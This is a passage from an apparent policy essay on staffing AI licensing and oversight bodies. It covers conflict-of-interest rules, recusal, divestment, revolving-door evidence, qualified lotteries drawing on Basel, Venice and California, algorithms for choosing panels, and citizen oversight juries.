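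The odds of voting for a drug under review were about 1.5 times as high for advisers with financial ties only to the drug's company as for advisers with no ties. The odds were about five times as high for advisers who sat on an advisory board for that company alone. If an adviser with no ties had a 50% chance of voting in favour, the chances for these two groups would be about 60% and 83%. Advisers with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like those with no ties.

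The money may not have caused all of this. A company may hire people as advisers because they already like its drugs. Recusal would help in either case, since it removes the biased member's vote.

Other researchers have found that conflicts of interest have little effect. A study of 221 FDA meetings between 2001 and 2004 found only a weak relationship between conflicts and votes, and excluding the conflicted members would not have changed any result, the trade publication Pink Sheet reported. The researchers, from the campaign group Public Citizen, still wanted members with large conflicts to stand aside. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes a later paper with a similar conclusion.

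These findings are compatible with Pham-Kanter's, because a modest bias in a few members rarely decides a vote. Suppose seven members of a nine-member board are equally likely to vote either way. If the other two each have a 60% chance of voting "yes", the chance of approval rises from 50% to 55%. If they each have an 83% chance, like the FDA advisers who sat on one company's advisory board, it rises to 68%. An AI board should probably worry more about a member with a continuing role at a single developer than about one who once gave a paid talk.

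The reassuring result about advisers with several ties may not carry over to AI. A doctor who consults for two rival drug makers has no obvious reason to favour either one's product. But all AI developers gain if a licensing board is generally quick to approve, so a member with money from five of them may lean towards approval every time. A member with shares in only one developer may lean towards rejecting a rival's application, and should stand aside from that case as well as from the developer's own.

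Recusal weakens an oversight board when there are only a few companies to oversee. If four of nine members have ties to the same large developer, only five can vote on its models, and three votes make a majority. Each remaining vote is then worth more to anyone who wants to buy it. The recused members may also know the company best. Before they leave the case, the board could ask them to answer factual questions in writing and open their answers to the developer's critics.

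Recusal is a good way to handle friendships, because members can't divest them as they can financial interests. The US National Science Foundation stops people from reviewing a grant proposal if they have written a paper with the applicant in the past four years. An AI board could use a similar rule for co-authors, former colleagues and people who have lived together. Someone other than the member should decide whether recusal is needed, since people tend to think they can judge their friends fairly.

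### Divestment and waivers

Members can completely remove a conflict over shares by selling them. Requiring this seems reasonable for any seat with a vote or access to secrets, since few other ties offer such a direct profit. The rule needs a threshold in dollars rather than a percentage of the company. American research agencies have required scientists to disclose holdings of 5% or more of a related company, according to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, but 5% of Anthropic would be worth $75 billion at its expected valuation of $1.5 trillion.

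Ordinary index funds can be an exception. If a member has $500,000 in a fund and 5% of the fund is in one developer, a 2% change in the developer's value is worth $500 to the member, which is unlikely to influence anyone.

Selling can be difficult, however. Shareholders in a private company usually need its permission to sell, so a former employee may need the developer's cooperation before joining a body that regulates it. The developer could refuse in order to keep a strict candidate away. A sale can also bring a large tax bill, though American law lets many officials postpone the tax if the government requires the sale and they put the proceeds into approved investments. The state can do little for an early employee who expects the shares to be worth ten times as much in three years.

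Governments sometimes waive their rules for people like that. In the United States, it is a crime for officials to take part in a matter that affects their own finances unless they have a waiver. The government can grant one if it considers the financial interest too small to affect the official's integrity. For FDA advisers, it could also consider whether the need for their services outweighed the conflict.

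The White House granted conflict-of-interest waivers in 2025 to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks had sold some of his holdings, but The New York Times counted 708 technology investments he still held, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. A spokeswoman for Sacks denied that he had a conflict of interest. Officials who work for the president can't easily judge whether his chosen adviser's financial interests are too large. An AI board should have someone other than the appointer decide on waivers, and should publish the approximate value of the holdings each member has kept.

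### Former employees and industry members

The European Union's panel of AI experts has stricter rules than the UN's. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI provider during their term, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publicly declare any interest that could reasonably seem to compromise them, including any arising from the circumstances of close family members. The European Commission also considers conflicts of interest when it assigns tasks.

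These independence rules apply "throughout the term of office", so someone could leave an AI company on Friday and join the panel on Monday. The rules don't specifically ban shares or grants, but members must declare any that could compromise their independence. While the Commission was drafting the rules, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) asked it to avoid any appearance of a conflict. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for the panels of the world's science academies, gives a reason for such caution: allegations can undermine a report even if its authors are fully competent. But almost everyone who knows AI well has some tie that could look bad, so banning every apparent conflict would leave very few candidates.

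Barring anyone who has worked for a developer in the past two years would reduce loyalty to old employers. It would also exclude the people who know how the newest systems work, and two-year-old knowledge of AI may be badly out of date. A narrower rule would let them join but keep them off their former employer's cases for two years. President Biden's appointees made a similar promise. The narrower rule would work less well at a body that spent most of its time on two companies, because a member who came from one of them could have to sit out much of the work.

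Another approach is to accept industry members but limit their number. American licensing boards, which decide who can work as a dentist, a lawyer or a hairdresser, show the risk of having no limit. Most members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists elected by other dentists. When beauticians and shopping-mall kiosks began to offer teeth whitening, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, and many did. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by active members of the trade it regulates is not immune from competition law unless the state actively supervises it.

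The law professor Rebecca Allensworth looked at 1,790 professional licensing boards in the United States and found that the law requires 85% of them to have a majority of members from the profession. In *The Licensing Racket* (2025), which draws on years of watching board meetings, she argued that the boards are hard on newcomers and forgiving towards established colleagues who have harmed people. An AI board with a majority from the largest developers might do the same. It could look tough by refusing licences to start-ups while approving its own members' models.

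The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a main committee with no direct ties to industry or government, and at most three experts with industry ties in each working group. That seems sensible because working groups mainly supply knowledge. On a voting board, though, even three members can be powerful. If three of nine members always vote "yes" and the other six are equally likely to vote either way, the chance of approval is 89%. With only one such member, it is 64%. A licensing board could get most of the benefit of industry experts' knowledge by giving them seats without votes and access to confidential information only about their own companies.

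### Working for the industry afterwards

None of these rules affects the job a member hopes to get next. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 789 notices filed over five years by former staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, that they intended to represent companies before the agency. They sometimes filed within days of leaving. Chicago Booth, which reported the count, noted that no one had proved any exchange of favours.

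Economists have two main explanations of how the prospect of a later job affects officials. Officials may go easy on companies that might hire them, or they may be tough because winning a hard case shows future employers how skilled they are.

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann found evidence that examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office were lenient toward prospective employers. Examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many later work for firms that file applications. In data on more than a million decisions, examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient toward other firms that might have hired them, and most lenient in years when firms were recruiting examiners.

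The evidence for leniency is strong, at least in a job where one person makes thousands of small decisions that hardly anyone checks. Marginal Revolution's *Revolving Door Patent Examiners* (2018) raised an innocent explanation, that examiners want to work for firms with good inventions. But the patents in question were cited less often by later patents, which makes them worse than others by one common measure. Better inventions also wouldn't explain why examiners became less generous when firms stopped hiring.

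SEC trial lawyers who later moved to private law firms seem, if anything, to have been tougher than those who didn't. In 2015 deHaan, Kedia and colleagues traced the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 of the SEC's civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the share of investors' losses that the SEC recovered, whether it named the chief executive as a defendant, and whether criminal proceedings followed. They did find some signs of leniency among the lawyers based in Washington who later moved to private firms.

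The difference probably comes from what the future employer wants. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC needs people who can win difficult cases, and it gets more business when companies fear the agency. A firm that files patents benefits immediately from a generous examiner. The revolving door's effects also vary across other agencies, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) cites research that reaches opposite conclusions about different parts of government.

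The prospect of a later job could make AI overseers either tougher or more lenient. A technical inspector who finds a flaw that a developer's own staff missed shows skill that the developer may want to hire. A board member who can quietly drop a demand for more tests is in a position more like a patent examiner's, and could win favour by being lenient. The body can encourage toughness by publishing its reasons and test results, which makes good work visible and favours harder to hide. But an inspector who is tough in order to win a job may exaggerate small faults to get noticed, or treat one developer harshly in the hope of pleasing its rival.

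A cooling-off period weakens both motives by delaying the later job. For one year after senior bank examiners leave the government, American law bars them from working for a bank they recently examined. A similar rule for Anthropic's trustees would have delayed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's August 2026 move from the trust to the company. For an AI board, the ban should cover every large developer, not only those the member voted on. It should also cover consulting and paid advisory roles, since a developer could otherwise pay a former member without employing them.

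A company can get around a one-year ban by promising someone a job that starts 13 months after they leave. A two-year ban would be safer, because the company's needs and managers may change, but an engineer who could earn $900,000 a year in industry would give up as much as $1.8 million. If the body kept paying its salary of $250,000 during the ban, the loss would fall to $1.3 million. With three members leaving each year, the body would be paying six former members at any time, at a cost of $1.5 million a year. That is cheap compared with the value of a single vote on a major release, though it may attract bad press.

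### Whether strict rules put good people off

Two bodies of research suggest that the effect of conflict-of-interest rules and limits on later jobs depends on the specific rule. In *Indecent Disclosures* (2023), David Szakonyi studied Russian local councils after a reform that increased scrutiny of councillors' income and property. Because councils held elections in different years, he could compare those already affected by the reform with those not yet affected. Fewer sitting councillors stood for re-election under the stricter rules. Szakonyi attributes this to office becoming less attractive to people who had used it to make or protect money. If so, disclosure improved the pool of candidates by leading some of these people to leave. Some honest people may also have left because they didn't want their neighbours, or criminals, to know what they owned.

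Some American states restrict the jobs that public utility commissioners, who set prices for electricity and other services, can take after they leave. In *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (2011), Marc Law and Cheryl Long found that fewer commissioners in these states went on to work in the private sector, as the laws intended. But the commissioners also had less relevant expertise and served for shorter periods. The laws may not be responsible for the whole difference, because states may pass them after scandals or for other reasons that also affect who applies.

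It makes sense that the two rules would affect different people. When members must declare their investments, an honest person loses some privacy, while a dishonest one loses a source of income. A ban on later work hurts honest engineers as much as dishonest ones, and perhaps more, because the dishonest can make up for it by taking money while in office. An AI body should therefore be strict about disclosure and share ownership, and more careful with job bans. It could protect members' privacy by publishing only company names and broad ranges of value, and giving the exact figures to an ethics officer.

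The councillors Szakonyi studied and the commissioners Law and Long studied had many possible careers outside the industries they dealt with. An AI safety researcher may have only a few, so a long unpaid ban could reduce the number of technical candidates more than these studies suggest.

### Shared beliefs and experts with several roles

Conflict-of-interest rules do least to address members' beliefs. Tucker and colleagues did not doubt the integrity of the UN panel's members, but noticed that the panel's emphasis on catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some of its most prominent members. After the panel's brief on the breach at Hugging Face, three of the same critics, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), objected in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had treated the breach mainly as a failure to align AI models with human intentions,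 when it was a company's failure to design and supervise its systems properly.

Both sides of that argument hold firm views about AI, and neither needs a financial motive to hold them. A body can make such differences useful by choosing members who disagree and letting them publish dissents. The UN panel's preliminary report presented a broad consensus and, on disagreement, mentioned only that no member endorsed every point. Readers would have learned more if it had explained which points the members disputed and why.

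A shared belief has more influence when the same person sits on several bodies. Yoshua Bengio, the world's most cited computer scientist according to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, co-chairs the UN panel and is a member of the EU panel. He has also chaired the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, and he leads the group that advises Canada's AI Safety Institute. Governments have good reasons to want him, but if three of these bodies reach the same conclusion, a minister may count it as three independent opinions even though he helped to form all three.

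Kahl examined how Bengio's British roles relate to one another. In 2025 the government announced that it would award a £720,000 contract, without competition, to Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, because the report he chairs needed staff who answered to him. Bengio also joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a government programme that funds research on controlling AI. The programme later granted up to £697,756 to LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, for a project he leads.

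The money went to the organisation, not to Bengio personally, and a minister told the House of Lords that the advisory board has no say in who gets grants. The minister's answer did not cover what interests board members had declared or whether any of them had stood aside. An adviser could also influence a programme's priorities before applications arrive, and it is not clear whether the board did so for the first round. Kahl raised these as questions for the government and did not accuse Bengio of anything.

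He suggests that each institution should consider an expert's other roles when they affect the work it is giving that person, and should not assume that someone else has checked. This would take very little effort. A strict limit of one official role per person would spread influence more widely, but it would force governments to compete for the few experts whom everyone trusts. A licensing board has more reason than an advisory panel to insist that its members hold no other official role, because licensing board members make binding decisions and will probably work full time.

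### Private overseers

Conflict rules for individuals may not be enough when the overseer is a business. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that the government authorise private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers that chose to take part would receive protection from some lawsuits over what customers do with their models. The government could authorise several bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

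Ball argued that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. Competition between private bodies could help with that, and they could also pay enough to hire engineers whom a public agency can't afford. The danger is that developers will prefer a lenient certifier, a "race to the bottom" that Ball recognised and proposed safeguards against. Suppose a certifier has five clients of equal size. Even staff who own no AI shares would know that refusing one certificate could cost their employer a fifth of its income. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that sold mortgage securities also paid for the ratings.

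A government that adopted this system could require developers to pay into a common fund, then pay the certifiers itself, so that a certifier would lose less money by displeasing any one developer. It would also need to write rules on disclosure, share ownership and cooling-off periods into each certifier's authorisation, because American criminal law on officials' conflicts of interest does not normally apply to the staff of private companies.

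## Drawing members by lot from a qualified pool

Conflict rules can remove candidates with known ties, but someone still has to choose among the rest, and anyone who badly wants a seat has a reason to influence that choice. Sortition, which means choosing office-holders by lot, removes the opportunity to do so. Few people would trust randomly chosen members of the public to license advanced AI models, so an expert body would normally use a qualified lottery, a random draw among candidates already screened for competence and conflicts of interest.

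### What a draw changes and what it leaves alone

If 40 candidates qualify for eight seats and the organiser draws names at random, each has a 20% chance, whether they are desperate for a seat or reluctantly let a colleague nominate them. In an ordinary contest, the desperate candidate could collect endorsements, flatter the appointer or make promises. None of that helps once the list of qualified candidates is final, and in *Women Have to Enter the Leadership Race to Win*, Goodall and Osterloh (2015) saw little sense in spending time or money on lobbying at that stage.

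Drawing lots also stops merit from affecting the choice among qualified candidates. Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, borrows the political theorist Peter Stone's point that any procedure that lets good reasons influence a choice also lets in bad ones, while a lottery shuts out both. Shutting out both makes sense when the remaining candidates are about equally able and outside pressure is strong, but not when one candidate is far better than the rest.

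A draw may also bring in people who dislike contests. Goodall and Osterloh argued that losing a lottery doesn't damage anyone's reputation, so well-regarded people who fear a public rejection might agree to stand. They expected this to matter most for women. Berger et al. (2020) tested the idea in a laboratory and reported that the share of women who chose to compete nearly tripled when the winner was drawn by lot from a preselected group instead of chosen on performance alone. The share of high-ability women who competed doubled. Men behaved much as before, and the entrants were no less qualified. A laboratory competition differs greatly from selection for public office, but the result fits the Essex management experiment, where men were keener than women to be in charge but did not perform better in the role.

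A lottery can't improve the pool it draws from. If ten of 40 qualified candidates sympathise with the AI developers, they will get two of eight seats on average. If the developers then encourage 40 more qualified sympathisers to apply, 50 of the 80 candidates will be sympathisers, and they will get five seats on average without anyone lobbying the appointer. An appointer might notice that the new applicants were oddly alike, but a random draw would still give them the same chance as everyone else. The organiser can prevent this by dividing the pool into groups and drawing a fixed number from each.

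Drawing members by lot also makes the power to decide who qualifies more valuable. If the screening panel thinks only former laboratory staff are competent, they will fill the board, and the draw will make the outcome look fairer than it is.

### Whether winning by luck makes leaders humbler

People who win a hard contest may conclude that they deserve whatever they can take. *How to prevent leadership hubris?* (Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether luck has the opposite effect, using 864 students in Zurich. The researchers randomly divided them into 144 groups of six, and everyone answered 30 general-knowledge questions under time pressure. In 48 groups the highest scorer became leader. In another 48 the researchers drew the leader by lot from all six members, and in the last 48 from the three highest scorers.

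The leader then chose one of four ways to divide money, and the other five members had no say:

| Choice | Leader receives | Each follower receives | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 210 units | 210 units | 1,260 units |
| Default | 220 | 190 | 1,170 |
| Selfish | 270 | 130 | 920 |
| Very selfish | 370 | 10 | 420 |

A unit was worth about 11 US cents, so a leader who chose the most selfish split instead of the equal one gained about $18 and cost each follower $22. Before anyone knew who would lead, group members had said how a leader ought to divide the money. The researchers told each group its most common answer, which in 90% of groups was the equal split. A leader who took much more than an equal share therefore usually knew that the group disapproved.

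| | Highest scorer | Drawn from all six | Drawn from top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' average score out of 30 | 15.5 | 11.8 | 12.1 |
| All leaders who chose a selfish or very selfish split | 15 of 48 (31%) | 14 of 48 (29%) | 13 of 48 (27%) |
| Overconfident leaders who did so | 11 of 28 (39%) | 6 of 17 (35%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| Other leaders who did so | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 31 (26%) | 10 of 23 (43%) |

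Overall, the selection method made hardly any difference to how selfishly leaders behaved. The gap between the highest scorers and the leaders drawn from the top three was two people out of 48, which could easily be chance. Leaders' selfishness in an earlier game with a stranger predicted their choice far better than the selection method did.

Berger and colleagues emphasised an effect that appears only among overconfident leaders, meaning those who thought they had answered more questions correctly than they had. Of these, 39% were selfish after winning on score and 12% after winning a draw from the top three. The researchers had predicted this, on the theory that winning a contest, unlike winning a draw, confirms an overconfident person's high opinion of themselves. But among leaders who were not overconfident, 20% were selfish after winning on score and 43% after winning the draw. Berger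 and colleagues called that pattern inconclusive and left it for later research. It still matters to an appointer, because a real board would contain both kinds of people.

Students estimated their own scores after learning whether they had become leader, which further weakens the result. Someone who has just learned they beat five others has good reason to raise their estimate, so the contest may have changed who counted as overconfident. The 28 overconfident contest winners and the 25 overconfident lottery winners may therefore have been different sorts of people to begin with.

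Berger and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the contest winners took more because their higher scores made it seem fair. They described the selection methods and typical scores to 168 other people and asked which split was most suitable. Only four of those who heard about the contest picked a selfish one.

Leaders drawn from the top three answered 3.4 fewer questions correctly than the contest winners, or 22% fewer. They scored barely higher than leaders drawn from the whole group, partly because the groups that drew from the top three happened to have weaker students. Contest winners answered 7.1 more questions correctly than their own followers, compared with 3.6 more for leaders drawn from the top three and 2.2 more for leaders drawn from the whole group.

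Whether a draw is worth this loss depends on how much harm a selfish leader does. It pays if

(fall in the share of selfish leaders) × (harm done by one) > cost of the lost competence

Given the overall fall of 4 percentage points, the harm would have to be at least 24 times as large as the loss from reduced competence. Given the 27-point fall among overconfident leaders, it would have to be about four times as large. In the paper's formal model, a well-designed mixture of contest and lottery always beats a pure contest. But the model assumes that the draw completely removes the effect of winning on a leader's behaviour, and the experiment doesn't support that assumption.

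Drawing by lot should sacrifice less competence when there are more candidates. If ability follows a bell curve, the average of the top three people out of six is about 0.56 standard deviations below the best. For the top three out of 100, the gap is about 0.31. Screening tests are also imprecise, so the candidate with the highest score is often not the best one.

All six members of each group in this experiment were automatically candidates, so it can't show whether a lottery deters people who want power for its own sake. The student leaders also held power for only a few minutes and had no skilled work to do, so a less competent leader did no harm. Protection against lobbying is a better reason for a lottery than the hope that it will produce humbler members.

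### Basel, Venice and California

In the 17th century a few powerful families controlled who became a professor at the University of Basel. A 1718 law introduced the *Wahl zu Dreyen*, or selection from three, which Berger and colleagues copied for their experiment. By their account, candidates sent proof of their qualifications to the university's governing body, which decided who was eligible. If two or three people were eligible, the university drew one by lot. If there were more, it divided the professors by lot into three groups, each group proposed one candidate by secret vote, and a final draw decided which of them got the chair. A family that wanted a chair for a nephew could no longer be sure which professors would sit together, and even a successful campaign gave him only a one-in-three chance.

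The city tried lotteries for political offices too. From 1688 it excluded a random third of the councillors from each vote, so that anyone buying votes would waste some of the money. That didn't stop the corruption, and from 1718 the council elected three candidates and drew the winner from them by lot. In 1740 it lengthened the shortlist to six. Doehne and Rost, in *Qualified lotteries can neutralize conflicts of interest in the appointment of individuals*, concluded from the city's records that family ties strongly influenced who gained office under ordinary elections, but mattered far less when the winner was drawn from preselected candidates. This is the best evidence that a qualified lottery reduces favouritism in real appointments, although it comes from a single city, where other things may also have changed over the century.

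Drawing lots can also reject an excellent candidate, as it did at Basel. Daniel Bernoulli, later one of the great physicists of the age, applied for two chairs there in the early 1720s and lost both in the draw. He went to St Petersburg instead and did not get a post in Basel for another decade. However, the Bernoullis were one of the university's powerful families, so those families' rivals may have thought the draw was working as intended.

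Venice used lotteries to choose the electors of its doge, the head of the republic. Under the procedure it adopted in 1268, officials drew 30 names from the Great Council, then cut them to nine by a second draw. The nine elected 40 people, and a draw cut those to 12. The 12 elected 25, and a draw cut those to nine. These nine elected 45, and a draw cut those to 11. The 11 elected 41, who elected the doge with at least 25 votes.

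Anyone the first nine electors proposed needed seven of their votes. A faction that controlled 40% of the council would have at least seven of the nine electors about 2.5% of the time, and at least three, enough to block any candidate, about 77% of the time. A faction could therefore often veto its enemies but rarely push through its own people, which favoured candidates most sides could tolerate. Bribery was also a poor investment, because nobody knew whom to bribe until the last draw.

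The republic used this system for more than five centuries. Berger and colleagues cite research contrasting Venice's stability with the civil wars of Genoa, which adopted partly random selection much later. Two cities are weak evidence for a general rule, but the design has an advantage for AI bodies that Basel's lacks. A board could draw its selection committee by lot and let that committee choose the members on merit. This would keep the benefit of careful judgment, and a developer would not know in advance whose judgment to influence.

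California's redistricting commission is a modern example on a much larger scale. Politicians who draw their own electoral districts tend to draw safe ones, so in 2008 the state's voters gave the task to 14 citizens. Applicants must have kept the same party registration, or none, for five years. In the previous ten years, neither they nor close relatives may have run for state or federal office, worked for a party or a campaign, lobbied, or given $2,000 or more to a candidate in any one year. In the first round, in 2010, the numbers fell as follows:

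| Stage | Who decided | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Online application and conflict check | State Auditor's office | More than 30,000 applied |
| Essays and letters of recommendation | Applicants who chose to continue | Fewer than 5,000 |
| Review and interviews | Three state auditors, themselves drawn by lot | 120, then 60 |
| Strikes | The four party leaders in the legislature | 36 |
| Random draw | State Auditor | First 8 members |
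| Final picks | Those eight members | 14 members |

The 60 finalists were 20 Democrats, 20 Republicans and 20 people from neither party. Each legislative leader could strike two people from each group, which let them remove a feared opponent but not install an ally. The auditor then drew three Democrats, three Republicans and two others by lot, so no leader could predict which of the remaining finalists would serve. Those eight added two more people from each group, partly to bring in skills and backgrounds that the draw had missed.

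The final picks matter because small draws are often lopsided. In 2020, about 20,000 people applied, yet the first eight members included no Latinos, the state's largest ethnic group. Four of the six people they added were Latino. An AI board could likewise draw most of its members and let them choose the rest to fill gaps, such as a lack of cybersecurity expertise. It should be warier of copying the strikes, because developers would use them to remove the candidates most likely to refuse a licence.

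The most serious criticism of the first round concerned the hearings held after the draw. In December 2011 Olga Pierce and Jeff Larson reported for ProPublica that Democratic politicians had secretly organised testimony from supposedly independent local groups, and that the commissioners had little ability to check whom witnesses represented. Commissioners rejected the claim that they had been fooled. Even so, careful selection had kept party operatives off the commission but not out of its hearings. An AI board of carefully chosen outsiders could have the same trouble with "independent" experts whom a developer had secretly paid, so it would need to ask witnesses, as well as its own members, about their funding.

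### Proposals for AI bodies

Companies have often set up AI ethics boards that outsiders dismissed as decoration. Google announced an external council in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, after employees objected to one of its members, the president of a conservative think tank. Conti and Seele (*The contested role of AI ethics boards in smart societies*, 2023) propose filling such boards through "qualified informed lotteries". Their two-step model combines a draw with the participation and deliberation typical of a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected people study a public question and make recommendations. They expect this model to make the boards more legitimate and limit the industry's influence.

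A draw would stop a company from hand-picking friendly critics, as long as someone else decided who qualified. The company could still ignore its board's advice, which was a large part of the original complaint. Google's employees might also have objected to a controversial person in the pool as strongly as they did to one on the council.

Other proposals start from the whole population. Hélène Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang suggested in *Fortune* (2023) that the UN commission randomly chosen citizens to help govern AI worldwide. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, argues that a wide variety of ordinary people should shape how AI develops, because otherwise a narrow elite will. Citizens' assemblies have influenced decisions such as the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion in Ireland. But the vast majority have fed into policymaking and left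 the final decision to others, according to *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* (2026), so they offer little evidence about how randomly chosen people would use binding power over an industry.

Bagg thinks open-ended policymaking is the wrong job for people chosen by lot. Writing good laws requires understanding how one policy affects another, which takes years to learn. New members would depend on the staff who set the agenda, pick the experts and summarise the evidence, making those staff an obvious target for lobbyists. The Fortune proposal illustrates the problem because it would leave groups that include leaders in AI to design and organise the deliberations, and those leaders have a large interest in which questions the citizens discuss.

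Bagg would instead use citizen oversight juries to check particular decisions by officials. A jury would sit for a few days or weeks, and the people drawn would have to serve, as they do in criminal trials. The jury would answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether officials had favoured a private company at the public's expense. It would hear arguments from both sides and apply a standard of proof set in advance by law. Depending on the law, a jury that found favouritism could overturn the decision or send it to judges, experts or legislators for further review.

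Bagg thinks jurors would be harder to corrupt than career officials. No one can influence who is selected. Jurors have no career in the field, so a company can't tempt them with a job, and cash bribes and threats are easier for the police to detect than hints about future employment. They also don't share the assumptions that officials and experts pick up from one another.

Bagg wrote about regulators in general, but the idea would suit an AI licensing board quite well. If the board approved a model after dropping a test that its staff had requested, a jury would hear from the staff, the board and a critic. It would then decide whether the board had dropped the test for a proper reason or to please the developer, but would not have to decide whether the model was safe. Much of the evidence would be emails and minutes, which ordinary people can follow. Some would contain technical secrets,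 though, which jurors could leak. The judge or official in charge could keep design details out of the hearing, but the developer would then have an incentive to label anything embarrassing as a design detail.

Bagg is most concerned by the objection that every additional body with a veto makes change harder. For AI, the effect depends on which decisions the jury can review. Reviewing only approvals would make the system more cautious, while reviewing only refusals would give developers a second chance. Allowing challenges to both would be fairer, but a rich developer could afford to challenge every refusal, while a small campaign group might manage one challenge a year. Public funding for challengers would reduce that imbalance.

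### How algorithms balance a pool of volunteers

Assemblies without compulsory service must rely on volunteers. Organisers send invitations to a large random sample, and those who accept form the pool. For the UK's national climate assembly in 2020, organisers wrote to 30,000 households, and about 6% of the letters produced a volunteer. Volunteers tend to differ from everyone else in education, age and political interest, so the organisers set quotas, such as a minimum number of members without a degree. A computer program then draws a panel that meets all the quotas.

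Correcting the pool in this way means giving people unequal chances. Suppose 60 people volunteer for a 12-member panel on AI, 48 of them work in technology, and the organisers want six members from technology and six from outside it. A technology worker has a 12.5% chance of selection and anyone else has a 50% chance. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, note that exactly equal chances are mathematically impossible when organisers have to reverse a skew, and that very high or low chances give people a reason to lie. In the example above, a technology worker who hid their job would be about four times as likely to get in.

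Flanigan and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, developed programs that make volunteers' chances of being selected as equal as the quotas allow, and organisers now use them widely. The programs choose among only a few possible panels, which has the side effect that two people may almost always appear together, or never. That would matter on an oversight body if the two were allies.

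de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, make the panel itself as unpredictable as possible. They maximise the entropy of the draw,

H = −Σ p(panel) × log p(panel)

where p(panel) is the probability of choosing a particular panel and the sum covers every panel that meets the quotas. If the quotas are the only constraint, H is highest when all of these panels are equally likely. In the example with 60 volunteers, there are about 11 billion of them. The result is the same as drawing 12 names from a hat, checking the quotas, and starting again until a draw satisfies them all. Doing this literally would take far too long with 20 or 30 quotas, but their program found a faster way in 78 of 86 real cases. Its panels also contained more varied combinations of characteristics. The volunteers' individual chances were less equal than under Flanigan's method, although a second version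 of the program lets the organisers set those chances first.

An unpredictable draw makes bribery and rigging harder, and a uniform draw leaves the organisers no discretion beyond choosing the quotas. For a small AI board with few quotas, drawing names from a hat would work. The organisers could draw numbered balls in public, as California does, which reassures people who don't trust software.

A selection algorithm can't correct for a trait that nobody has measured. If 20% of men and 20% of women want power for its own sake, and such people are twice as likely as others to volunteer, they will make up a third of the volunteers of each sex. A panel perfectly balanced by sex will still be one-third power-seekers on average, and so will a panel balanced by age, region and education if the same pattern holds in those groups. Quotas only work for characteristics that organisers can check and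 that candidates don't mind revealing, which rules out low honesty-humility. Character checks therefore have to come before the draw, and they have the weaknesses of integrity tests and references described in earlier sections.

### Staff influence, refusals and accountability

Members chosen by lot from the general public would probably rely heavily on an AI oversight body's staff, because they could not tell whether a summary of a 300-page safety case had left out the most important page. Members drawn from a qualified pool would rely on staff less, since they can read the safety case themselves, but they would bring back some of the shared assumptions and career hopes that Bagg wanted to avoid. It seems sensible to use each method where its weakness matters less, with experts from a qualified pool judging whether a model is safe and randomly chosen citizens judging whether the experts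 were honest.

Some people will also turn down a seat. Democracies can compel citizens to serve for two weeks, but none is likely to force an engineer to spend several years on a licensing board, so the organisers would have to ask candidates for a firm commitment before the draw. Some would still withdraw. Gambhir and colleagues studied how to choose an assembly that keeps its size and balance after last-minute dropouts, including when many people drop out for the same reason. They found that preparing for an unlikely worst case tended to give worse results than preparing too little.

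A developer might cause some of the dropouts from an AI board. If the organisers publish an ordered list of reserves, a developer can see who would replace a hostile member, and may offer the hostile member an attractive job before the term starts. Making a fresh draw from the same group of candidates for each vacancy would make the replacement uncertain. The conflict rules would also need to bar anyone drawn for a seat from taking a job with a developer for a while, even if they never served.

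The hardest objection to answer is that a lottery weakens accountability. Voters can punish a politician who appoints a bad regulator, but nobody is to blame for a bad draw. A member who is chosen by lot and can't serve again has as little to fear from the public as from the industry. The body can publish reasons for its decisions and let courts or citizen juries review them. This makes bad decisions visible, but the public still has no say in who makes them.

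Voters may dislike selection by lot. Swiss federal judges depend on political parties for their seats, and campaigners proposed drawing them by lot from candidates approved by an expert committee. In November 2021, 68% of voters rejected the proposal. Californians have been more supportive of their redistricting commission, and about 72% voted to keep its state senate map in 2012. But in November 2025 they replaced its congressional map until 2030 with one that Democratic politicians had commissioned, in response to Republican redistricting in Texas. A body chosen by lot has no party or patron with a reason to defend it, and an AI board that blocked a popular product could also be overridden.

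## Terms, renewal and protection from removal

Tenure rules affect how much members learn and whom they need to please. Someone who leaves an AI board after two years may never know the developers well enough to challenge them, while someone who stays for 20 may come to think like them. A member who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please whoever decides on it. The two intelligence committees of the US Congress are a useful comparison because they do similar secret work and both began with limits on service, but only one still has a limit.

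### Why Congress limited service and the Senate stopped

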